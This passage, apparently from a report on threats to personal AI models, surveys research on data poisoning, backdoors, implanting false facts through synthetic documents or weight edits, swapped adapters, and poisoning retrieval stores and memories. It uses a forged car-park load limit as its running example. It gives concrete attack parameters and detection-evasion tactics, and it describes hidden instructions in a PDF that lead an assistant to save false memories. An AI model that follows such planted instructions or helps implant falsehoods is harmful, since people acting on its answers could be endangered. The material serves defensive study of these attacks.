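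The corrections did not contain the trigger, so an owner could write similar ones without knowing what the trigger was. But the team knew which behaviour to correct. An owner who doesn't know that the model omits corrosion warnings when a certain project code appears would not think to write 100 examples about those warnings. She would have to rely on general clean training, which works more slowly. In Pythia, continued pretraining on clean text weakened the language switch only gradually.

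*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught refusal (2 per cent) produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. When only 0.5 per cent were poisoned, clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, deactivated the backdoor.

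Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour, in which a trigger makes an agent run a harmful command. After the poisoned pretraining, they put each model through a full course of clean training. The backdoor survived when 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was poisoned. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times 250, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4 per cent of the triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single run, but it suggests that 250 documents are enough only for a very simple behaviour.

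Whether a backdoor lasts in the engineer's model depends largely on how her firm updates it. The backdoor may fade if the firm continues to train the existing adapter on new, clean documents, but if the firm rebuilds the adapter from the whole archive every quarter, it trains on the altered documents again each time.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data strengthened the effect of poison, contrary to the assumption so far that it either dilutes poison or has no effect on it. In most of their tests, they trained LoRA adapters on small open models.

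In one test, researchers trained a model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got one that had fallen out of use since the 1830s. The model then answered Michael's questions on other subjects in a 19th-century manner only 8.1 per cent of the time. When the team added 20,000 examples in which other users asked for a bird and got a name still in use, Michael's rate rose to 71.9 per cent, while other users rarely got old-fashioned answers. The model that graded the answers was lenient, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain, but the increase is far too large for that to explain.

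Clarke and colleagues explain it as a problem of attribution. In the first set, every example contains both Michael and a question about birds, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the old-fashioned style, and it tends to settle on the birds. The added examples have birds without the style, which leaves Michael. They put this into a simple formula for L, the share of the unwanted trait that appears when the trigger does:

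$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. Clean data doesn't change the term c/n_p, so an attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in one of the team's tests.

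This contradicts Souly and colleagues less than it seems to. In their Llama tests, every poisoned example had a counterpart in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. Even the smallest dataset included this contrast, and the larger ones added mostly unrelated material. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that clean data can also weaken poison. They cite earlier work on preference training in which attackers who controlled less than about 5 per cent of the data failed to create a general-purpose backdoor.

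An engineer's archive is full of the kind of clean data that makes a backdoor more precise. If someone altered 250 of her reports that share a project code, the other 39,750 documents would include thousands of similar reports without the code. A suspicious firm that trained a test model on the 250 alone might find nothing wrong with that model.

### Applying the count to 40,000 documents

Two hundred and fifty documents are 0.6 per cent of the engineer's archive. The 50 to 90 examples that were enough for GPT-3.5-turbo would be about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. A tamperer who spent three minutes on each file could alter 250 in under 13 hours. Someone who then checked 100 documents at random would have a 47 per cent chance of opening at least one altered file, and would still have to recognize it. If the tamperer had altered only 70, the chance would be 16 per cent.

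These numbers are extrapolated from experiments with chatbots and triggers, and the true count for her archive could be higher or lower. Training software may cut a long report into dozens of examples, or go through the archive several times, so 250 poisoned examples might come from far fewer than 250 files. The count also depends on the behaviour being taught. Leaving out a warning when a project code appears is probably harder to learn than writing gibberish, because the model has to recognize where the warning belongs and still write a sensible answer without it. Changing the car park's limit from 1.5 to 2.5 differs from both because it plants a false fact and needs no trigger. None of these experiments gives a count for a fact that appears in a single report.

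Souly and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They tested a narrow set of simple behaviours, did not show that their pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, and leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar criticism, noting that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The objection about size matters less here, because firms often build personal models on base models of about 8 billion parameters, well within the range the experiment covered.

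Anthropic also argues that attackers have always been limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any document into a company's training data, not by how many they could write. This is reasonable for someone who posts text on the web and hopes that a large developer will collect it. It offers little reassurance to the engineer's firm, where a colleague with write access to the shared folders can already add documents to the training data.

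An employer who adds ten more years of files to a personal model makes tampering harder to find without making it much harder to do. In the smallest Panza archive, which has 150 emails, 50 altered ones would be a third of the total, and the owner could read all 150 in an afternoon. In an archive of 40,000 documents, 50 altered ones are easy to miss.

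## Planting false facts in a model's weights

The models in the 250-document experiment behaved normally until a trigger appeared. A tamperer who wants the engineer's model to give 2.5 as the car park's load limit needs it to give that wrong figure to every colleague who asks, without a trigger, and to stick to it when one of them doubts it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly a false claim can take hold in a model. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chatbot model with 70 billion parameters, and measured how far each one spread into the model's other answers.

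They did this for AI safety research, where controlling what a model treats as true could be useful. Someone who wants to falsify a personal model could use the same methods.

### Three ways to implant a claim

Prompting puts the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, without changing the weights. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues had another language model write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

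Direct editing changes selected weights by calculation instead of by training. It relies on a simplified picture of how a language model stores facts. When the model reads a subject, such as the name of a car park, one of its layers produces a list of numbers, k. A table of weights, W, turns k into another list that steers the model towards an answer. The editor works out which list, v*, would lead to the false answer, and changes W so that k produces it. In a simplified form, the calculation is

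$$W' = W + \frac{(v^{*} - Wk)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying the new table by k gives exactly v*. The list u determines what else changes. If u is at right angles to the lists for other subjects, the model's answers about those subjects stay the same. AlphaEdit, the editing method that Slocum and colleagues tested, protects other knowledge in roughly this way. It uses 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text to identify what to preserve.

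Synthetic document fine-tuning takes the most work. The team first described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences. They then used a language model to list kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, generate ideas for specific documents, write them and revise each one once. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model. The team then trained a LoRA adapter on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

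Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. One model that had learned a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned the drug when someone asked about choosing a career in health policy. A short marker at the start of each synthetic document reduced the problem further, because the model learned to raise the subject mainly when the marker was present.

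### How deep the claim goes

A model can repeat a claim without using it anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore looked for three signs that a model had done more than learn to repeat a claim: it uses the claim to answer related questions, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as true facts.

Researchers trained a model on the false claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model used the claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how quickly very hot ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fit the true or the false version. In a separate test, models trained only on English documents also gave answers that matched their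 false claims when asked directly in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

If the engineer's model had absorbed the false load limit this thoroughly, a colleague could get a dangerous answer without asking about the limit itself. If she asked how much weight 800 square metres of the deck could carry in total, the model would give 2,000 kilonewtons (about 204 tonnes), when the true limit allows only 1,200 (about 122 tonnes). The reply might never mention the false figure of 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre.

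To challenge the model, the team told it that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The team also tested Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers. Letting Qwen reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference, and it changed its mind partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one transcript, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

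The researchers examined the model's internals with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes as it processes them. They trained the ordinary probes on general knowledge. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 topics with no implanted claims. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. These probes had been trained on other implanted falsehoods, so a false claim that they still classified as true was very hard to tell from real knowledge.

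Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Prompting got the model to use most claims in practical tasks, but the model often gave them up when challenged. Only synthetic document fine-tuning implanted claims that the model usually kept when challenged, and the fine-tuned models sometimes argued back, citing details from the invented documents.

### Plausible claims and absurd ones

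The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. The table gives the results for synthetic document fine-tuning. A model's cutoff is the date its original training data ends.

| Kind of claim | Example | Claims in the main tests | Under challenge | Passed the stricter probes as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | 5 | Mostly held | All |
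| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | 5 | Mostly held | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | 5 | Mostly held | None |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | 9 | Some gave way | None |

The score for events after the cutoff slightly overstates how well the method works, because the team had picked surprising real events and reversed them, so the false versions seemed likely even to a model with no extra training. The stricter probes may also have picked up side effects of the training, such as how often the synthetic documents describe things as unexpected, so a claim could fail the test without the model having rejected it.

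Plausible claims also needed fewer documents. Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000, and the false claim typically began to take hold somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000. By 10,000, the subtle falsehoods and the events before the cutoff scored highly on simple questions, while scores for the egregious claims kept rising with more documents. For the plausible claims, training many times on 2,000 documents worked about as well as training once on 40,000. For one egregious claim, about a supposedly common habit among programmers, using the smaller set in this way cut the share of answers that agreed with the claim from 80 to 50 per cent.

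The team could partly predict these results from the probability the model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question before any fine-tuning. On most of their tests, that probability explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation in how well the different claims were implanted.

Some false claims affected a model's answers in one setting but not in another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model fine-tuned on a false fact may not really believe it, and may instead be playing a role or responding to the context. That matters a great deal to someone studying whether AI systems lie. The more practical worry for the engineer's firm is that if her model used 2.5 in calculations but gave 1.5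 when asked directly, it would pass a known-answer test made up only of direct questions.

It is unclear whether more capable models will resist false facts better. Slocum and colleagues found that, among open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones absorbed false claims at least as readily as smaller ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, suggest that more capable models could be harder to mislead because they have firmer prior knowledge and better notice conflicts with it. Their models had 7 to 27 billion parameters, so this is a conjecture about larger ones.

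### Documents labelled as false

A warning label may not protect a model from false training documents. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that somebody had inserted it into the training data to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of exactly which parts were untrue. In a third, the notice described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

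The labels weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. When the team asked the model directly whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognized that they were false. During training, it either did not apply this ability or applied it and learned the content anyway.

One kind of label did work. The team trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When they tested the model without the instruction, it no longer treated the claims as true. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training shaped a role the model was playing and did not change its ordinary answers.

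Engineering firms keep old drawings and stamp them "superseded", so their archives contain many false figures that are labelled as out of date. If the finding applies to these archives, the stamp may do little to stop a model from learning the old figures. The car park's original drawings give 2.5, so training on them could push the model towards the wrong limit even without tampering. One stamped drawing is far less than 40,000 labelled documents, though, and could well have no effect. Still, an owner who finds forged reports should remove them from the training data before rebuilding the model, and not rely on marking them as forged.

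### One changed value in the engineer's archive

None of these experiments planted a fact from somebody's private work, so what follows about the car park is inferred from the results on public facts.

A general-purpose language model has no information about this car park, so changing its limit from 1.5 to 2.5 contradicts nothing the base model has learned. The false limit is therefore most like the planted events dated after the cutoff, which resembled real knowledge more closely than the other planted facts did. Similarly, if the archive records that a client always wants two quotes and someone changes it to one, no textbook contradicts the change. A false value of this sort may therefore be easier to plant than a public falsehood about gravity or cakes.

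The false limit may be easier to implant than the true one. A load of 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre is a common design figure for car parks, whereas 1.5 reflects corrosion in one particular building. A base model trained on design codes would probably give a figure close to 2.5, and training implants a claim more easily when the model already assigns it a high probability. A tamperer might only have to remove the true figure for the model to produce the false one.

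The number of documents required, however, makes tampering harder. False claims began to take hold at 2,000 documents, far more than the single report in which one value was changed. The model might not learn the altered limit, just as it might not have learned the correct one. If a tamperer added 2,000 generated documents about the car park, they would make up almost 5 per cent of the enlarged archive, and anyone who opened 100 files at random could expect to find about five on the same deck, which would look very odd. Someone who controls the training job can avoid this problem by training the model on the extra documents without adding them to the archive.

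The rest of the archive may also contradict the change. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a model trained on conflicting data tends to adopt the claim that appears most often. Suppose the engineer mentioned the limit of 1.5 in her report, in two emails and in the minutes of a meeting. If a tamperer changed only the report, the true figure would still outnumber the false one three to one. The engineer's name on the genuine documents might not do much to make the model favor them. When the team revised their synthetic documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones or none, the change made no difference to how well the model adopted the claims.

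Training on copies of the altered report would probably teach the model the false claim only shallowly. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, a model trained on paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on many kinds of documents, but it was much less likely to use the claim in its reasoning. A tamperer who pasted 2.5 into many near-identical reports might get a model that recites the wrong limit and then recommends something inconsistent with it, which a careful colleague could notice.

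Putting the false limit in the system prompt would be far simpler. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models abandoned false facts when challenged, apparently because the true facts were still in their weights. This weakness might not apply to a model that never learned the true limit. But experiments by Sutradhar and Roger suggest a different weakness. They trained a model to treat any claim in a tagged part of its prompt as its own knowledge, and it did worse with events after the cutoff than a model fine-tuned on each claim. The model had no other source for these events, and often said that the information came from its prompt. A colleague who reads that the limit comes from "the provided facts" at least knows where to check, but would have no such pointer if the false limit were in the weights.

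### Medical misinformation in training data

The best-known earlier experiment on planting false facts in a model was in medicine. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) reported a simulated attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to spread harmful medical errors.

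Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to write 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. They trained their larger, 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens. 0.001 per cent of that is about a million tokens, or some 1,700 articles, which would have cost less than $4.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models, which include questions from medical licensing and entrance exams. A broad exam has at most a few questions about any one drug or operation, so a model can be wrong about the subject the attacker chose and lose hardly any marks.

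The team had more success checking what the models wrote. They broke each passage into simple statements, such as that a certain drug treats a certain disease, and looked for each one in a knowledge graph, a public map of medical concepts and the relations between them. This caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages. The reported F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, was 85.7 per cent, which implies that roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. The method also needs a good reference. The graph they chose had 416,302 relations, while another well-known medical database contained only about 11 per cent of the true statements in their test. The engineer's firm would have to write its own reference for its buildings.

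Alber and colleagues trained small models from scratch, which builders of personal models rarely do, and those models only continued text. Later researchers have worked with finished chatbots. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) covers two kinds of attack, malicious instructions in the prompt and fine-tuning on poisoned samples, and reports that both open and proprietary models were vulnerable.

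Benchmarks also still fail to detect some of the damage. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned models, each on documents about a single false claim, and gave them three general tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The scores changed no more than they would by chance. Yet the models had become much worse than the original at telling whether various people, places and things were real or fictional.

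### PoisonGPT and edited model files

A tamperer with access to a finished model can edit its weights directly, without using training documents. In July 2023 the French security startup Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, using an editing method called ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin. It answered other questions much as before, and its accuracy on a benchmark for toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

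Mithril then uploaded the file to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the account name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" in "EleutherAI". A developer who overlooked the missing letter would have downloaded the wrong model and had little reason to suspect it.

Medical researchers later showed that such editing works on more than one fact. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, published in 2024, describes inserting false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1 per cent of its weights. The team tested the method on 1,025 such facts and found that the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

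These successes contrast with the poor results of direct editing in the tests by Slocum and colleagues, probably because the claims were of different kinds. PoisonGPT needed to connect one short question with one wrong name. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant whole stories, and had to break each one into single sentences that the editing method could handle. They found that edits worked best when the subject and the answer were only a few tokens long. A load limit is a short answer, but "the upper deck of the car park on such-and-such a street" is a long subject, so it isn't clear which result would apply to the engineer's model.

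### Altered adapters

PoisonGPT changed a large file that many people could compare with the original. An adapter is a much easier target, because only the firm has a genuine copy. The firm also replaces the adapter whenever it retrains the engineer's model, so a new file date looks routine.

After an attacker swaps the adapter, the base model still matches the version its developer published, and the archive still gives the limit as 1.5. Someone who suspected tampering and searched all 40,000 documents would find nothing wrong with them.

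A very small adapter is enough to plant false facts. Slocum and colleagues normally used adapters of rank 64. When they cut the rank to 1, the lowest possible, one pass through the 40,000 documents was much less effective at implanting the false claims, but ten passes restored most of the effect. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 numbers, about 0.05 per cent as many as the table. The formula for direct editing also produces a change of rank 1, since it multiplies one column of numbers by one row. An edit like the one in PoisonGPT could therefore be distributed as an adapter, without changing the base model's file.

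Nor would a tamperer necessarily need the engineer's archive. The system can add a second, smaller adapter on top of the genuine one:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA + ba$$

Here b and a are a single column and row trained only on the false load limit. In principle, the combined model would keep the engineer's style and nearly all her knowledge, with one figure changed, but the small adapter and her personal model could interfere with each other. Slocum and colleagues trained their small adapters on a general chatbot, so their result doesn't show how one would behave on top of a personal model.

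Work by Sutradhar and Roger suggests a more flexible kind of altered adapter. They used LoRA to train an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a tagged part of the prompt. The model learned to accept whatever appeared there. On simple questions about claims not used in training, it answered as though the claim were true, without mentioning the prompt, 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger intend the method for safety research, not for deployed models. Someone who slipped such an adapter into a personal model could later change a fact by editing one line of the prompt, with no further training.

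That would probably work less well for the car park than for public facts, because the model tended to attribute anything it didn't know to the prompt. It also backed down more often when repeatedly challenged than models fine-tuned on one claim. To falsify a single load limit, a tamperer would do better to train the false figure in directly.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models trained on several of the same false facts and reports that this training leaves traces researchers can read if they have the original model to compare. The system could detect a swapped file with less effort by checking a digital signature each time it loads the adapter. That check would not catch an adapter that the firm itself had trained on altered documents, because the firm would have signed that one too.

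## Planting false entries in a retrieval store or memory: laboratory tests

Retrieval stores and persistent memories are easier to reach than adapters because they keep taking in new text. In laboratory tests, researchers have planted entries by chatting with an assistant as an ordinary user, and by writing a document that another person then opened with an assistant.

### How the software chooses what the model reads

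An embedding's list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. Most systems compare two vectors, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

For the top line, the software multiplies the first number of a by the first number of b, the second by the second and so on, and adds up the products. The bottom line is the length of a times the length of b. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Piehl, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *ER-MIA*, a study of attacks on AI memory, write the whole retrieval step as

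$$R(q, M) = \underset{m \in M}{\text{Top-}k}\ \cos(\phi(q), \phi(m))$$

Here q is the question, M is the set of stored entries and φ is the embedding model. The software ranks the entries by their cosine similarity to the question and gives the language model only the top k.

Suppose, in the car park example, that an embedding had just three numbers, measuring how much a text concerns this car park, permitted loads and corrosion. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without such plain meanings.) A colleague asks what load the upper deck can carry, and the question's embedding is (1, 1, 0). Someone has added a forged note to the store.

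| Entry | Vector | Cosine with the question | Rank before the forgery | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged note giving the limit as 2.5 | (5, 5, 1) | 0.990 | – | 1 |
| Minutes of a meeting about the limit, with no figure | (3, 2, 0) | 0.981 | 1 | 2 |
| The engineer's report: 1.5, because of corrosion | (2, 2, 1) | 0.943 | 2 | 3 |
| Email about parking permits for lorries | (3, 1, 0) | 0.894 | 3 | 4 |

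If k is 2, the model now receives the forged note and the minutes instead of the minutes and the report. The report is still in the store, unaltered, but it ranks below the forgery because it also discusses corrosion, which the question didn't mention. A careful document can match a short question less closely than a note that only answers it.

A larger k would let both the true and the false entry reach the model, which would have to choose between them. This offers limited protection. Piehl and colleagues attacked two memory systems that retrieve ten entries by default. When they planted one false memory for each question in one of them, Mem0, at least one false memory reached the model for 98.6 per cent of questions. Raising k to 30 increased that to 99.95 per cent and made the answers slightly worse.

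### PoisonedRAG and the size of the archive

Research on poisoned retrieval stores largely starts with PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues described in 2024. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts to the store. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) reports that the model gave the attacker's answer in close to 90 per cent of cases. It also describes CorruptRAG, a later attack that needs only one text.

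One text is far fewer than the 2,000 or so documents at which false claims began to take hold in a model's weights. The difference arises because a false entry in a retrieval store has to outrank only the few entries closest to the question. The engineer's other 39,999 documents therefore do nothing to protect her report on the car park. Other genuine text on the same deck could protect it if that text matches the question well.

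Piehl and colleagues later reported a much smaller effect when they adapted PoisonedRAG to Mem0 and A-Mem, which both store notes drawn from past conversations. The attack reduced F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, by only 4 to 13 per cent. This is hard to compare directly with the earlier result, because a wrong answer that shares many words with the right one can still earn a decent F1. The team also used PoisonedRAG as a baseline for their own attack, so they may not have made it as effective as it could be. Their own attack cut F1 by 40 to 52 per cent with one false memory per question and by 47 to 62 per cent with two.

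### A document that writes to memory

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied how someone with no access to an assistant could plant a memory in it. They call this sleeper memory poisoning.

In the car park example, a contractor might send the firm a PDF with an instruction hidden in its text. A colleague opens the PDF with the assistant and asks for a summary. The assistant should treat the PDF only as material to summarize, but the language model receives the request and the PDF together and can treat an instruction in the PDF as one from the user. It then saves a false memory, for instance that the deck's limit is 2.5, and writes the summary. Weeks later, when another colleague asks about the deck, the software retrieves the memory and the model answers from it, without needing the PDF. The contractor never had access to the model, the memory or either conversation.

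The team tested six models that were current in spring 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. It assembled 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory to plant. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings, code and financial transcripts. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs or the assistant's conversational behaviour. In the other 200, it concerned actions an agent would take.

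Some assistants choose what to remember, while others rely on a separate program, called a memory manager, that reads the conversation and chooses for them. The team tested both arrangements. It then tested 400 of the false memories in new conversations that did not include the original document, checking whether the system retrieved them and whether the model acted on them. At this stage, a separate language model, rather than a cosine ranking, selected the relevant memories. Half of the new conversations were on a subject related to the false memory.

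The table gives the results, in per cent, for the preferences, beliefs and behaviour, with related questions in the last two columns.

| Model | Assistant stored it | Memory manager stored it | System retrieved it | Model acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 92 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 91 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 90 | 83 |
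| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 91 | 78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 95 | 85 |

The memory manager stored fewer false memories because it received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, not the document. The false claim had to appear in the reply before the manager could store it. In a smaller comparison of five managers, the share of false memories stored ranged from 24 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main tests used Flash-Lite, so the table shows something close to the worst case for that arrangement. A firm that buys a personal model may never learn which small model manages its memory.

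The attack in the table used wording that the team refined by automated search. A cruder attack that put the claim in an invented user review at the end of the document never worked on Claude when the assistant did its own storing, and worked on the two GPT models 3 to 4 per cent of the time. It worked on the other three models 62 to 79 per cent of the time, so an attacker needs little skill with some assistants.

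Most models did not warn users about failed attempts. In the cases on preferences and beliefs where Claude stored nothing, it told the user about the suspicious instruction or openly rejected it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, GPT-5.5 identified the hidden instruction in its private reasoning, decided to ignore it and gave the user a normal reply. After such a reply, the engineer's colleagues would have no reason to question the contractor.

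When asked unrelated questions, the system retrieved the false memories about preferences and beliefs only 3 to 8 per cent of the time, and a model that received one acted on it in at most 6 per cent of cases. This limits the damage, but it also makes the tampering hard to detect by testing the model on other subjects.

### Multiplying the rates

For the attack to succeed, the system has to store the false memory, retrieve it later and act on it. The chance of all three is

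$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{stored and retrieved})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". For GPT-5.4, the figures in the table multiply to 0.994 × 0.94 × 0.42, or 39 per cent. Reporting only the 99.4 per cent would make the danger look more than twice as large.

The multiplication works only if each rate is measured on just the cases that passed the previous step. Suppose that 1,000 people open a poisoned document. The assistant stores the false memory for 800 of them, later retrieves it for 720 and acts on it for 360, so the attack succeeds 36 per cent of the time. The conditional rates are 80, 90 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 36 per cent. If someone instead reports all three as shares of the original 1,000, the rates are 80, 72 and 36 per cent. Multiplying those gives only 21 per cent, because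 it counts the early failures again at each later step.

The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* emphasizes that false memories led to the attacker's intended actions in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations, but this counts only memories that the system had already stored and retrieved. Readers could therefore overestimate how often the whole attack succeeds. The 60 per cent figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored only 6.5 per cent of the false memories about agent actions. The system retrieved 94 per cent of such memories, so multiplying the three rates gives just under 4 per cent for the whole attack.

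These products are estimates, because Pulipaka and colleagues tested retrieval and use on the same number of memories for every model, however few that model had stored itself. Claude, for example, had stored only about 15 of the 200 on agent actions. The memories a model stores may differ from the rest in how often it acts on them. The team therefore also calculated success rates for the whole chain. For related questions, these were between 41 and 74 per cent for preferences and beliefs and between 3 and 66 per cent for agent actions. Multiplying the separate rates gives GPT-5.4 79 per cent on agent actions, well above the 66 per cent that was the highest whole-chain rate for any model, so at least in this case multiplication overstates the risk.

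### What other attacks assume and what they damage

Success rates are hard to compare across studies because the attackers have different starting positions and goals. MINJA comes from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), and InjecMEM comes from *InjecMEM* by Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Piehl and colleagues' ER-MIA has a general and a targeted version.

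| Attack | What the attacker needs | Harm that the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA | An ordinary user's access to an agent whose memory several people share | One chosen mix-up, such as looking up the wrong patient |
| InjecMEM | One message to the agent, and a full copy of the language model it runs on | One chosen reply to questions on a topic |
| ER-MIA, general | Knowledge of past conversations, and a way to get text into memory | Loss of accuracy across all questions |
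| ER-MIA, targeted | A list of questions, and a way to get text into memory | Wrong answers to those questions |

MINJA's assumptions fit the engineer's model if all her colleagues' conversations with it are stored in one shared memory. Giving each user a separate memory would help, though *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* points out that an attacker could pose as another user. It adds that letting old memories fade does little to stop an attacker who can plant a new one just before the victim asks a question.

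InjecMEM needs only one message, but it also requires full access to the underlying language model. That access is often easy to get, because many personal models run on open base models that anyone can download. Tian and colleagues also found that an attack prepared on one model carried over to larger models of the same family and to fine-tuned versions. The engineer's firm has a fine-tuned version of an open model.

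They report that the system retrieved their planted entry in up to 35.4 per cent of cases and that the attack succeeded in up to 76.6 per cent. The second figure is presumably the success rate among retrieved entries, because the attack can't succeed without retrieval and they define their goal that way. If both figures come from the same test, the whole attack worked about 27 per cent of the time.

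ER-MIA is the best evidence on the crudest kind of damage, which makes a personal model worse at everything. Piehl and colleagues used LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations spread over many sessions. In the general attack, they planted false counterparts to genuine memories, close to them in the embedding space. Some contradicted the original memory, some were statements that nothing was known about its subject, and some were the original with its words shuffled.

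With Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, overlap with the correct answers (F1) fell by 38 to 73 per cent on Mem0, depending on the kind of counterpart, but by only 6 to 27 per cent on A-Mem. Combining several kinds on Mem0 raised the loss to as much as 88 per cent. These losses are relative, and Llama's F1 on Mem0 was only about 24 per cent before the tampering. But Gemma 3, a model nine times as large, lost between 50 and 74 per cent on Mem0 in a smaller set of tests.

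On Mem0, entries denying that anything was known did more harm than entries contradicting the facts. In the engineer's model, a denial might make the assistant reply that it has no record of a limit for the deck. Entries with shuffled words did the least harm but still reduced Mem0's performance by 38 per cent, which suggests that a memory full of garbled near-duplicates could do real damage even if nobody intended it.

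The general attack adds at least one false entry for each genuine memory it targets, so damaging all 3,000 of the engineer's entries would roughly double the size of her memory. An owner who merely counts the entries each month would notice. *Hub-based memory poisoning*, Root's thesis at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, describes an attack that needs fewer false entries. Some positions in an embedding space are close to a wide range of questions, so entries placed there are retrieved repeatedly and displace genuine ones. The attacker doesn't need to know what anyone will ask.

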